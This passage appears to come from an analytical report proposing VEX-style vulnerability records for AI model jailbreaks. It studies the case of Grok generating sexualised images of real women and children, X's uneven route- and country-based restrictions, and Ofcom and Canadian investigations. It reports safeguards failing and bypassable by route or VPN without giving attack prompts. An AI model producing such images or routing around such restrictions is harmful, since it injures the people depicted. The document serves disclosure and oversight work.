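| affected | customers should act | a rate above the threshold |
| fixed | this version contains the repair | the corrected configuration, a date and a retest |
| under investigation | the supplier doesn't know yet | the next test, and who will run it |

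A supplier that chooses "not affected" has to give a reason, for instance that the vulnerable code isn't present or that built-in protections already stop an attack. AI records could use the same rule. A company that builds on the August snapshot with its own classifier might be able to claim "not affected" because of the classifier. A software supplier can sometimes establish such a claim by reading the code, but this company would need to measure the jailbreak's success rate with the classifier on.

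Adding "fixed" to the three statuses in the ExampleCo record would distinguish a repaired version from one that never had the flaw. "Under investigation" is narrower than "unknown" because it implies that somebody is looking, and nobody may ever look at the withdrawn February snapshot.

Longpre and colleagues say that FLARE-AI supports VEX with the statuses "exploited, investigating, remediated". These don't match the four standard VEX statuses, and "exploited" is a poor substitute for "affected" because a version can have a flaw that nobody has used yet. VEX statements also usually refer to a CVE identifier, which most jailbreaks don't have, so a shared AI flaw record would need its own identifier.

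### Grok's image tools

In late December 2025, X added a feature that let users edit images on the platform, including images other people had posted. Users soon got Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that Grok was at one point producing more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation after X replied.

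Mann (2026) explains in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom wanted to establish whether X had updated its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. Ofcom's announcement named only the Grok account on X. The relevant change could have been a change to the image model or its safeguards, or the addition of the new editing feature, and each would set a different deadline for the assessment.

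X's account of the repair in mid-January was just as hard to check. *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* (Storey) quotes X's announcement of "technological measures" to stop the Grok account editing images of real people in revealing clothing. X also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. The quoted statements mention access routes but no model version, corrected component or test result.

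The restrictions differed by route. The table combines X's statements with those that Ofcom later described for the standalone Grok service:

| Route | Restriction | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Grok account on X | no editing of images of real people in revealing clothing | all users |
| Grok account and Grok within X | no generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar | countries where this is illegal |
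| Standalone Grok | no generating or viewing images of real people in revealing attire | not specified |
| Standalone Grok, added later | no viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content with its image tools | UK internet addresses |

*UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualised images when prompted. That result can contradict X's claim only if the tester used a route and country that the restrictions covered. A tester in London and another in a country without the block could get different results from the same model on the same day. A VPN could also change the result by making the tester appear to be in another country.

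Canada's privacy commissioner published a fuller official account on 11 June 2026. Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place* explains that Grok's image generation had moved from another company's model to xAI's own Aurora and then to Grok Imagine, which was available on all three routes. The commissioner therefore identified the model family and the editing feature, about five months after the UK investigation began.

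Grok Imagine launched in July 2025, according to Mondaq's *What The OPC's Grok Decision Means For Your Organization*, and xAI didn't complete its privacy assessment until March 2026. The surge began soon after the editing feature arrived, so the feature is a likely cause. But xAI could also have changed the model or its safeguards in December, and the timing alone can't rule that out.

The commissioner's main complaint about the repair was that the companies hadn't shown it worked. The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until they could. The companies refused, though BetaKit reports that they agreed to submit quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence that the safeguards worked. Those documents would be much easier to compare if each named the model version, the route and the country tested.

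On 14 October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on its own investigation into X. It had used its legal powers to gather a large amount of information from X but hadn't yet reached a provisional view. The issues it listed were how X assessed risk, how easily users could report illegal content, and how X decided what to remove. Ofcom doesn't mention a missing model version as an obstacle, and may well have learned privately which versions were involved.

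The official findings therefore don't show that the missing version numbers hindered either regulator. In Canada, the regulator had no proof that the safeguards worked and no power to order a suspension. In the UK, gaps in the law kept Ofcom from investigating how people created illegal images in standalone Grok.

Outsiders can't demand xAI's internal records. They can test each route today, but without the identity of the December system they have no baseline for comparison. A public record could at least list the December configuration as affected, with its version unknown, and mark each restricted route "unknown" until someone publishes a retest.
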